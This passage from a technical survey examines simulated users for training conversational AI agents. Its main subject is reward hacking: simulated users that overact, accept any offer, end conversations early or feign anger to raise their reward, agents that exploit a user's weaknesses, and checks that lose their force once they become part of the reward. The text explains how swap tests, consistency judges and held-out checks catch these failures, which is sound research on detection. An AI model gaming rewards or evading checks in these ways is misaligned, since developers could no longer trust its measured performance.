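SFTUser-14B learned only by imitation. In *MIMESIS*, Phan and colleagues also use reinforcement learning before they freeze the simulated user. They start with human conversations, some of which include people's own notes on why they sent a message and how they felt about the reply. The simulated user learns to write a similar private thought before each message. It then earns rewards for a range of simulation tasks. In one task, it has to display one of 13 behaviours found in real conversations, such as keeping its criteria to itself, gradually changing what it wants, or not cooperating when the agent asks for clarification.

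Freezing the simulated user after this training prevents the agent and the user from adapting to each other, but it does not undo shortcuts that the user learned in the first stage. The reward for the 13 behaviours, for example, depends partly on whether the simulated user expresses its assigned behaviour. A user could increase that reward by overacting, say by refusing to clarify anything, and every agent would then train with the exaggerated version. Phan and colleagues limit this incentive by also scoring naturalness, timing and consistency with the task.

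The results suggest that any such exaggeration is fairly mild. On τ-bench, the agent's success rate with every purpose-built simulated user was within 10.3 points of its success rate with real people. With every off-the-shelf model, the gap was at least 14.9 points. Phan and colleagues then trained agents in eight environments with either *MIMESIS* or GPT-5.5 as the user, and tested them with nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. The agents trained with *MIMESIS* did better with all nine.

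Nine unfamiliar simulated users make a much better test than one, but they are less independent than nine people would be because language models share many habits. For instance, if most of the nine explain themselves too clearly, an agent that relies on clear explanations could do well with all of them and still disappoint real customers.

Phan and colleagues also use the simulated user's private thoughts to teach the agent. After each reply, a coach reads what the user thought and said next, and writes a short note about what the user needed. A copy of the agent that can see the note then shows which words of the reply the agent should have made more or less likely. The finished agent works without notes. The coaching improved results with all nine test users, so at least part of what the agent learned was not specific to one simulated user. The method could still, in principle, teach the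 agent one user's peculiarities faster than an ordinary reward would.

### Telling an exploiting agent from a gaming user

When developers train an agent and a simulated user together on a shared reward, that reward can rise for several reasons. The agent may have become better at its job, or it may have found a weakness that the simulated user had from the start. The simulated user may have learned to accept anything. The two may also have developed habits that work only between them, such as a phrase that both treat as agreement.

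The reward curve would be the same in each case, but a developer can tell the cases apart by replacing one side with a held-out counterpart while keeping the other side fixed. The table shows invented scores for each explanation in its pure form, assuming that a held-out counterpart paired with the untrained version of the other side would score 0.4.

| Pairing | Better agent | Exploiting agent | Gaming user | Habits of the pair |
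|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both before training | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both after training | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trained agent, held-out user | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Held-out agent, trained user | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Trained agent, original user | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Replacing the simulated user shows whether the agent's improvement carries over to other users. Replacing the agent shows whether the simulated user has become easier for every agent, as it would if it had learned to accept any price for the invented bicycle. If neither swap gives a high score, the developer can pair the trained agent with a saved copy of the original user. The score will stay high if the agent is exploiting a weakness that user had from the start, and fall if it relies on a habit the pair developed together.

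A frozen user does not change during training, so it cannot learn to game its reward. Testing the agent with a different user is therefore enough to show whether the agent improved or exploited the original user. For this reason, the *LOGIGEN* result is informative even without a test of DeepSeek with another agent.

The shared-reward experiment in IB-RL included only the first swap. The salesperson did badly with a held-out customer, which rules out a straightforward improvement but fits all three of the other explanations. Testing the trained customer with a held-out salesperson could have shown whether the customer had become too easy to persuade.

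In practice, causes can be mixed, and a held-out user may be harder or easier to serve than the training user. It is therefore better to compare improvements than raw scores, as in the table of Suh and colleagues' results. If $S(\theta, u)$ is again the success rate of agent $\theta$ with user $u$, the part of the agent's improvement that fails to carry over is

$$\big[S(\theta_1, u) - S(\theta_0, u)\big] - \big[S(\theta_1, h) - S(\theta_0, h)\big],$$

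where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the agent before and after training, $u$ is the frozen training user and $h$ is the held-out one. This takes a fair number of conversations. With 400 for each of the four success rates, all near 50%, the result has a standard error of about 5 points, so a developer could miss a small amount of exploitation.

A swap can also mislead if the held-out counterpart has the same weakness as the original. An agent that has learned to mention deadlines will seem to have improved if the held-out customer also gives in to them. Using a model from another developer as the counterpart reduces this risk, and using real people reduces it further. A trained user that gets high scores with a held-out agent may have learned to explain itself more clearly, which isn't gaming. Determining whether it is gaming requires comparing what it accepted with its private goal.

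Finally, the held-out counterpart has to actually play the user. A language model might refuse to, for example, and the score would then be zero whatever the agent did. A developer who looked only at the trained agent's score would see it drop to zero and might blame exploitation. But the untrained agent would also score zero, and getting the same score from such different agents is a good reason to read the transcripts.

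## Consistency checks: what they compare and what they miss

A consistency check tests whether the simulated user's words and decisions in a single conversation fit its private goal, its character and what it said before. Swapping one side of a conversation for a held-out counterpart, by contrast, takes hundreds of conversations and evaluates a model as a whole. A language model usually acts as the judge in a consistency check, and the checks differ mainly in which texts the judge compares.

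Three invented conversations make the differences easier to see:

- The bicycle buyer, whose limit is 100, asks about the brakes, hears a price of 130 and says "OK, I'll take it". It never mentions a limit.
- A shop customer has four requests: return a kettle, change a delivery address, ask about a warranty and cancel a subscription. It makes the first two, thanks the agent and says goodbye.
- A bank customer wants a late fee removed. Its private goal says that it remembers paying on 3 March, two days before the deadline. It tells the agent this, the agent merely repeats that the payment was late, and the customer replies that it must have paid late and will pay the fee.

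All three end politely, and a reader who didn't know the private goals might see nothing wrong with the first two.

### Comparing lines with the prompt and with each other

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated patients, students and chat partners. Simulated patients with depression tended to recover within a few turns. In earlier research, an AI teacher could talk simulated students into a learning style that was easier to teach, which led to reward hacking.

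There are three consistency scores. Let $P$ be the prompt given to the simulated user and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ the simulated user's lines in the conversation. The judge $J$, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't.

$$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

$$C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\,\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

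$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the prompt, and line-to-line consistency is the share that don't conflict with any earlier line. For question-and-answer consistency, a language model writes $K$ questions about the prompt, such as whether a patient with social anxiety enjoys crowds. It compares the answer in the prompt, $a_k$, with the answer the conversation suggests after turn $t$, $\hat{a}_{t,k}$.

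Prompt-to-line consistency catches the bank customer, whose concession conflicts with its memory of paying on time. Going by the formula, the judge compares the prompt with one line at a time, so it would catch the bicycle buyer if the line were "I'll take it for 130" but not if it were "OK, I'll take it", which leaves out the price. The shop customer passes because each of its lines fits the prompt and the score doesn't account for requests the customer never made.

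Line-to-line consistency catches only the bank customer, who first says it paid on time and then says it didn't. This measure can differ widely from prompt-to-line consistency. An untrained Gemma model playing the student scored 0.93 on line-to-line consistency but only 0.51 on prompt-to-line consistency, so it seldom contradicted itself but often departed from its assigned way of learning.

Question-and-answer consistency could catch all three, if the questions cover the right points. Once the buyer agrees to 130, the conversation suggests a limit of at least 130, which conflicts with the prompt. But the score may also penalise a customer for revealing information gradually, because a question about the subscription has no answer in the conversation until the customer mentions it.

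All three scores are averages, so one bad decision has little effect on them in a long conversation. If 19 of a buyer's 20 lines are fine, its prompt-to-line score is 0.95, even if the other line accepts a price far above the buyer's limit. A single line in the wrong tone could lower the score by the same amount.

### How far people agreed with the judge

Thirty people rated conversation excerpts on a scale from 1 to 6, and Abdulhai and colleagues counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent. The judge agreed with people on 75% to 90% of prompt-to-line ratings, depending on the role, and on 90% to 94% of line-to-line ratings. For question-and-answer consistency, agreement ranged from 50% for chat partners, which is about chance level, to 78% for patients.

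In the paper's tables, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time on average, and people agreed with each other 73% of the time. The text gives these averages as 77% and 69%. In both cases, the judge agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But people disagreed on more than a quarter of the ratings, so their ratings aren't a very firm standard for testing the judge.

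Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play the three roles. Their summary describes the consistency scores as rewards and reports that the method reduces inconsistency by over 55%, although the experiments used only prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. That score rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, so "over 55%" fits only the chat partners.

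It also appears to describe a rise in consistency rather than a fall in inconsistency, and the two percentages can differ greatly. The untrained model had scored 0.619 as a chat partner in an earlier test. A 58.5% rise from there would give about 0.98 and cut the share of inconsistent lines from 38% to 2%, a fall of 95%. The improvement is large on either reading, but it is in the score that the model was trained on. People's ratings of the trained model supported this finding, though they covered only ten conversations.

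Abdulhai and colleagues warn that their method may penalise justified changes of mind. Suppose the bank's agent had produced a record showing that the payment arrived on 7 March. The customer would have a good reason to concede, but conceding would still conflict with the prompt and its own earlier statements. A simulated user trained on this reward could learn to ignore good evidence, which is no more realistic than giving in too easily.

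### Too short to contradict itself

A conversation may appear consistent only because it is short. A simulated customer that leaves after one message has no earlier line to contradict, and its line-to-line score is undefined because the formula divides by $T-1$, which is zero. The judge has one pair of lines to compare when the customer writes two lines, and 45 pairs when it writes ten.

Rewarding line-to-line consistency could favour conversations that end early. If the judge finds a conflict in 1% of pairs of lines, independently of one another, the expected score is 0.99 for a conversation with two lines and about 0.95 for one with ten. A simulated customer could also raise its score by giving only replies such as "sure" and "sounds good", which rarely conflict with anything.

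Self-contradiction may not be the main problem with simulated users in customer service. Jain and Sandhu had a language model write 2,141 criteria for judging simulated users on the τ-bench family of tasks, each tied to an exact passage in the user's instructions. Their list of possible faults includes self-contradiction, but none of the criteria tests for it. The simulated user still broke its instructions in some other way in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

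### Keeping track of the goal

Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, describe an example much like the wrong lamp, in which a simulated customer accepts a refund as store credit although its goal rules this out. They sorted the failures in about 50 conversations, in which two small language models played the user. The user confused or forgot parts of its goal in 33% of cases, contradicted the goal in 23%, and ended the conversation too early or failed to end it in 21%.

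Goal-state tracking splits the simulated user's private goal into parts and has a language model update the status of each part after every turn. Each fact about the user and each rule for its behaviour starts as "aligned", and one violation makes it "misaligned" for the rest of the conversation. Preferences start as misaligned and become aligned once the user expresses them. Tasks and requirements start as "incomplete" and can become "attempted" or "complete". A task counts as attempted if the user did enough but the agent or the system prevented it from succeeding, and the final score treats it the same as a complete one.

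The shop customer clearly fails this check, because two of its tasks are incomplete when it says goodbye. The bank customer contradicts a fact about itself, but its task of getting the fee removed might still count as attempted, since the agent refused.

For the bicycle buyer, the result depends on how the method classifies the limit. If "never pay more than 100" is a rule for behaviour, agreeing to 130 breaks it, and no number of sensible lines can make up for that. If the limit is a preference, the buyer fails because it never mentioned the limit, which is the wrong reason. Under that classification, a buyer who said "I'd like to pay 100 at most" and then paid 130 would pass.

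Ten annotators with graduate-level education tracked 30 conversations by hand, and 85.7% of their statuses matched the language model's. Agreement was lowest for rules of behaviour, at 72.7%, among the five categories. The method is therefore least reliable in the category where a price limit would help most.

Mehri and colleagues also combined the five categories into an equally weighted reward and trained two small models on it. On a set of 150 difficult goals, the Qwen model's average score rose from 72.3% after imitation to 75.4% after reinforcement learning. It completed or attempted 98.3% of its tasks, up from 88.0%, and expressed more of its preferences. But its consistency with the facts about itself fell from 60.3% to 51.8%, and its consistency with the rules for its behaviour fell from 38.9% to 34.0%. A simulated user can therefore score higher on consistency overall while becoming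 less consistent in the respects that should stop it from agreeing to anything. The Llama model improved in all five categories, so this decline isn't inevitable.

### Examining the end signal

A check can also stop a mistake before it takes effect. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated users that ask for unavailable services, go off topic, express anger or send incomplete messages. These users still had to give the agent all the information it needed, because otherwise its failures would have revealed little about the agent.

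When the simulated user produces an end signal, a tracker first checks whether the user has left out any information from its private goal. If something is missing, a language model adds it to the user's message and the conversation continues. A second component, the ending verifier, then judges whether the user is really finishing. If the user isn't, the program deletes the end signal.

In one example, a traveller tells the agent to go ahead with a flight booking and sends the end signal in the same message, which leaves the agent no chance to make the booking. Under the verifier's instructions, "please go ahead" is a sign that the conversation isn't over, and the user may end it only when just thanking the agent or quitting in anger.

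The verifier judges the conversation without access to the private goal, so the shop customer's polite goodbye would pass. The tracker would catch it and add the warranty and the subscription to the message. Neither component would stop the bicycle buyer from agreeing to pay 130 when its limit is 100. If the limit were on the tracker's list, the buyer would still agree to 130 and would say in the same message that it can't pay more than 100.

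Shim and colleagues didn't train the simulated user, but deleting premature end signals could be useful in training. A penalty for ending a conversation early has to outweigh whatever the user gains by it, whereas a deleted signal saves no turns and earns no reward. The exception for anger would need attention, because a simulated user that gets more reward for short conversations could learn to act angry.

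*EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, uses a similar rule: a test call is invalid if the simulated caller gives the agent important information and hangs up in the same turn. Of 714 calls that the benchmark's judge flagged, 63.9% ended prematurely, which was the most frequent fault. In 52.9%, the caller didn't follow its instructions for making decisions, and many calls had more than one fault. These are shares of the flagged calls, so they don't give the rate of early hang-ups among all calls.

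### Which check catches what

The table applies the definitions to the three invented conversations and assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Check | Buyer pays 130 | Customer leaves with two requests unmade | Customer concedes the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-line | Only if it names the price | No | Yes |
| Line-to-line | No | No | Yes |
| Question-and-answer | If a question covers the limit | If a question covers the requests | Yes |
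| Goal-state tracking | If the limit is a rule | Yes | Yes |
| Information tracker | No | Yes | No |
| Ending verifier | No | No | No |

The checks that catch the bank customer's concession would probably also flag a concession made after the agent had shown the payment record. They can tell the two cases apart only if the user's goal specifies what would justify a concession, for instance "give in only if the agent shows you a dated record". *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) uses goals this detailed. If a booking fails for Wednesday, the user must try Thursday next, and skipping to Friday counts as an error.

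Real judges make mistakes. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated user has a mock phone, Jain and Sandhu could use a program to compare the user's actions with the required ones. The user had skipped a required action in 54 of 658 conversations. In 23 of those, the language model that judged the user found no fault under any of its criteria. Simulated users sometimes describe an action without carrying it out. One said it was turning off airplane mode but left it on.

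A program could catch the bicycle buyer just as easily by comparing the agreed price with the limit, but it couldn't do this for a goal such as "get a fair price".

Agreement about facts needs a different test from agreement to offers. A check in *ARGUS* fails a simulated user that confirms an email address the agent made up, and passes one that corrects the agent or says it isn't sure. The same rule wouldn't work for prices, because the buyer should accept a seller's offer of 95 even though it is as new to the buyer as an offer of 130.

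### Good agents and bad agents

These checks all examine conversations without altering the agent. Another approach is to change the agent on purpose and see whether the simulated user reacts as people do. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI system. Without telling the participants, the researchers assigned about 80% of the shopping tasks to a helpful agent and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and searched with only part of the product information.

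Their test, which they call counterfactual validation, prepares a simulated user only with conversations that involved the good agent and then has it talk to the bad one. If $b$ is the rate of some behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation, the test compares two changes:

$$b_{\text{sim}}(\text{bad}) - b_{\text{sim}}(\text{good}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_{\text{people}}(\text{bad}) - b_{\text{people}}(\text{good}).$$

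A simulated user that has merely memorised how pleasant conversations go should change too little.

Two of the three simulated users reacted to the bad agent much as people did, becoming more frustrated, asking more clarifying questions and accepting fewer recommendations. One was a Gemini model fine-tuned on the conversations, and the other received three similar real conversations as examples at each turn. The third had only a prompt, which told it to quit if it felt too annoyed. According to Google's article about *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), it remained unnaturally polite and patient.

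A classifier trained to recognise simulated conversations gave all three simulated users an average probability of 0.4% of being human. Two of them still reacted to the bad agent in roughly the right way, so a developer who relied only on such a classifier would have missed the difference between them and the third.

The participants also rated their own satisfaction after each task, turn by turn, which gives a rare look at how well a judge can infer what a user feels. A language model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.17 with the participants' own. Other people who read the conversations did no better, at 0.16, but the model and these readers agreed with each other much more, at 0.58. High agreement between a judge and human annotators can therefore mean that both misread the user in the same way. (These are rank correlations, on which 1 means the same order throughout.)

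The test is less informative about empty acceptances. Among people, the acceptance rate was 10.8% lower with the bad agent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't give a reliable human figure to match. The shoppers also chose clothes to their own taste and had no written limit. Meshi and colleagues tried only one kind of bad agent and note that people might react differently to one that is long-winded or repeats itself.

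### Deliberately poor offers

The same idea works better for empty acceptances if the private goal has a clear limit. A developer can have the agent offer the bicycle at 95 in some conversations and at 130 in others, with the same wording, and compare how often the buyer accepts. These prices are invented.

| Simulated buyer | Accepts 95 | Accepts 130 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its limit | 90% | 2% | 88 points |
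| Accepts anything | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Refuses anything | 4% | 2% | 2 points |

A test with only poor offers can't detect a buyer who refuses everything, and the traps for UserLM-R1 have the same limitation. If the developer tests both good and poor offers, the difference between the buyer's responses is large only when its decision depends on the price. The developer can also keep the offer at 130 and raise the buyer's limit to 150, and the buyer should then accept.

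For the bank customer, the agent would sometimes show a payment record and sometimes just repeat its claim. Varying the agent's behavior is less useful for the shop customer, because counting that customer's requests is simpler.

The agents in such a test also need to vary in how hard they bargain, because GPT-4.1 made nearly all its losing deals with one tough opponent. Detecting rare failures takes many trials. If a buyer accepts 1% of poor offers, 100 trials will miss the problem 37% of the time, and 300 trials about 5%.

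### Accepting only on evidence

A check can test what the simulated user knew when it agreed. The best evidence that training can teach a model to agree only when it has the necessary information comes from *PROVE*, which studied the paired AI agents described earlier rather than simulated users. Those agents may accept each other's work only after reading its complete log. When the log was too long to send, training with Luo and colleagues' evidence-based reward cut the share of verdicts that accepted the work anyway from 72.5% to 5.5%.

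A program checks whether the log arrived. It removes the spaces, cuts the log into 50-character pieces and requires at least 99% of them to appear verbatim in the messages. The check doesn't use a language model, so the agents can't earn the reward by sounding careful.

When messages could be long enough to hold the log and it arrived complete, the trained agents accepted the work 92.3% of the time, almost the same as before training (92.0%), so they hadn't simply learned to refuse. Luo and colleagues also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts and the untrained one in 69.0%, so the trained agent's lower rate didn't depend on its partner having the same training.

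Even an exact check can be too strict. In the setting with longer messages, 36.4% of the trained agents' acceptances that the program counted as unverified came after a complete log whose formatting it didn't recognise.

A similar reward would prevent a simulated customer from accepting an offer without seeing the evidence, but it would not stop the bicycle buyer, who has seen the price and agrees to it anyway. The reward would also have to check whether the evidence supports the decision.

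### When most alarms are false

Suppose that a simulated user games its reward in 50 of 1,000 conversations. A check catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others. (These numbers are invented.) It then raises 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of the flagged conversations are real cases, and it misses another 10. In general, if a share $h$ of conversations is hacked, $s$ is the share of those that the check catches and $f$ is the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are true is

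$$\frac{h\,s}{h\,s + (1-h)\,f}.$$

The rarer the problem, the smaller the share of alarms that are true. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a more recent benchmark in the τ-bench family, two annotators with customer-service expertise reviewed 194 conversations and found only 4 in which the simulated user made errors that could prevent success. At that rate, about 14% of the same check's alarms would be true.

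Shim and colleagues' check for missing information flagged 37 of 1,230 conversations. In 18 of the 37, nothing was missing, and the check had failed to connect related terms such as "Wi-Fi" and "internet" or "Visa" and "credit card". It made such mistakes in only 2% or 3% of the conversations where these words came up. In another ten, the simulated user had left out something that would have been odd to say, such as a backup plan it turned out not to need. In the other nine, it had left out background details, such as an interest in gaming.

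A check with many false alarms can still be useful. If the developer in the invented example throws out all 135 flagged conversations, the developer loses 95 good ones, but only 1.2% of the remaining 865 are hacked, down from 5% before the check. A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged conversations, would leave 32 true alarms and about 10 false ones. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is probably not true of two language models with the same prompt.

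The developer can also estimate the overall rate without knowing which alarms are true. If the check flags a share $a$ of all conversations, then

$$h = \frac{a - f}{s - f}.$$

With 13.5% flagged, this gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. The estimate holds only while $s$ and $f$ stay the same, and training can change both.

### Inside or outside the reward

Suppose the developer makes the check part of the simulated user's reward and deducts points for every flagged conversation. The 40 hacked conversations that the check catches now earn less, so training eliminates that kind of hacking. The 10 that it misses keep their high reward, and training makes them more common. If they grow from 10 to 200 in 1,000, the check misses all 200 and flags 10% of the other 800, so the number of flagged conversations falls from 135 to 80 while the number of hacked ones rises from 50 to 200.

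A check not used in training might still catch 80% of the new cases. It would raise 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, and the formula would give a rate of 20%. This is the main argument for keeping at least one check outside the reward.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* shows why the second measurement matters. A small judge rewarded a model for predicting a person's next message, and the model's score rose steadily during training. The researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to the messages people had really written, which did not count towards the reward. The average log-probability (closer to zero is better) fell from −3.56 to −4.4. For a version that reasoned before replying, it fell to −10.2, although the judge scored this version higher. In blind comparisons with real messages, people preferred the untrained model's replies 36.5% of the time and never preferred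 those of either judge-trained version.

An outside check has to differ from the check used in the reward, because a trick that fools one may well fool the other if they are similar. Using a second language model from another developer helps a little. A program that compares prices with limits, or a person who reads a sample of conversations alongside the private goals, differs much more.

Keeping every good check out of the reward would also be a mistake, because training would lose the incentives the checks could provide. Exact rules seem the best candidates for the reward. Nothing a simulated buyer says can make a program treat 130 as less than 100, although the buyer can still look for behaviour the rule doesn't cover, such as hanging up. Judges that rely on impressions are easier to fool, so they need either regular retraining, as with UserLM-2.0's discriminator, or a separate check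 on their verdicts. The same is true of the willingness scores that the customer in IB-RL gives itself, because the judge that audits them is part of the reward.

A check can also lose its independence without being part of the reward. If a developer trains 20 simulated users and keeps the one with the fewest alarms, that choice favours users whose mistakes the check misses. The effect is much weaker than that of training on the check directly, but the chosen user's alarm rate will still tend to understate its mistakes. Measuring the alarm rate again on new conversations removes the part of this bias that came from luck, but finding mistakes that the check can't recognise requires a different check that the developer didn't use to make the choice.
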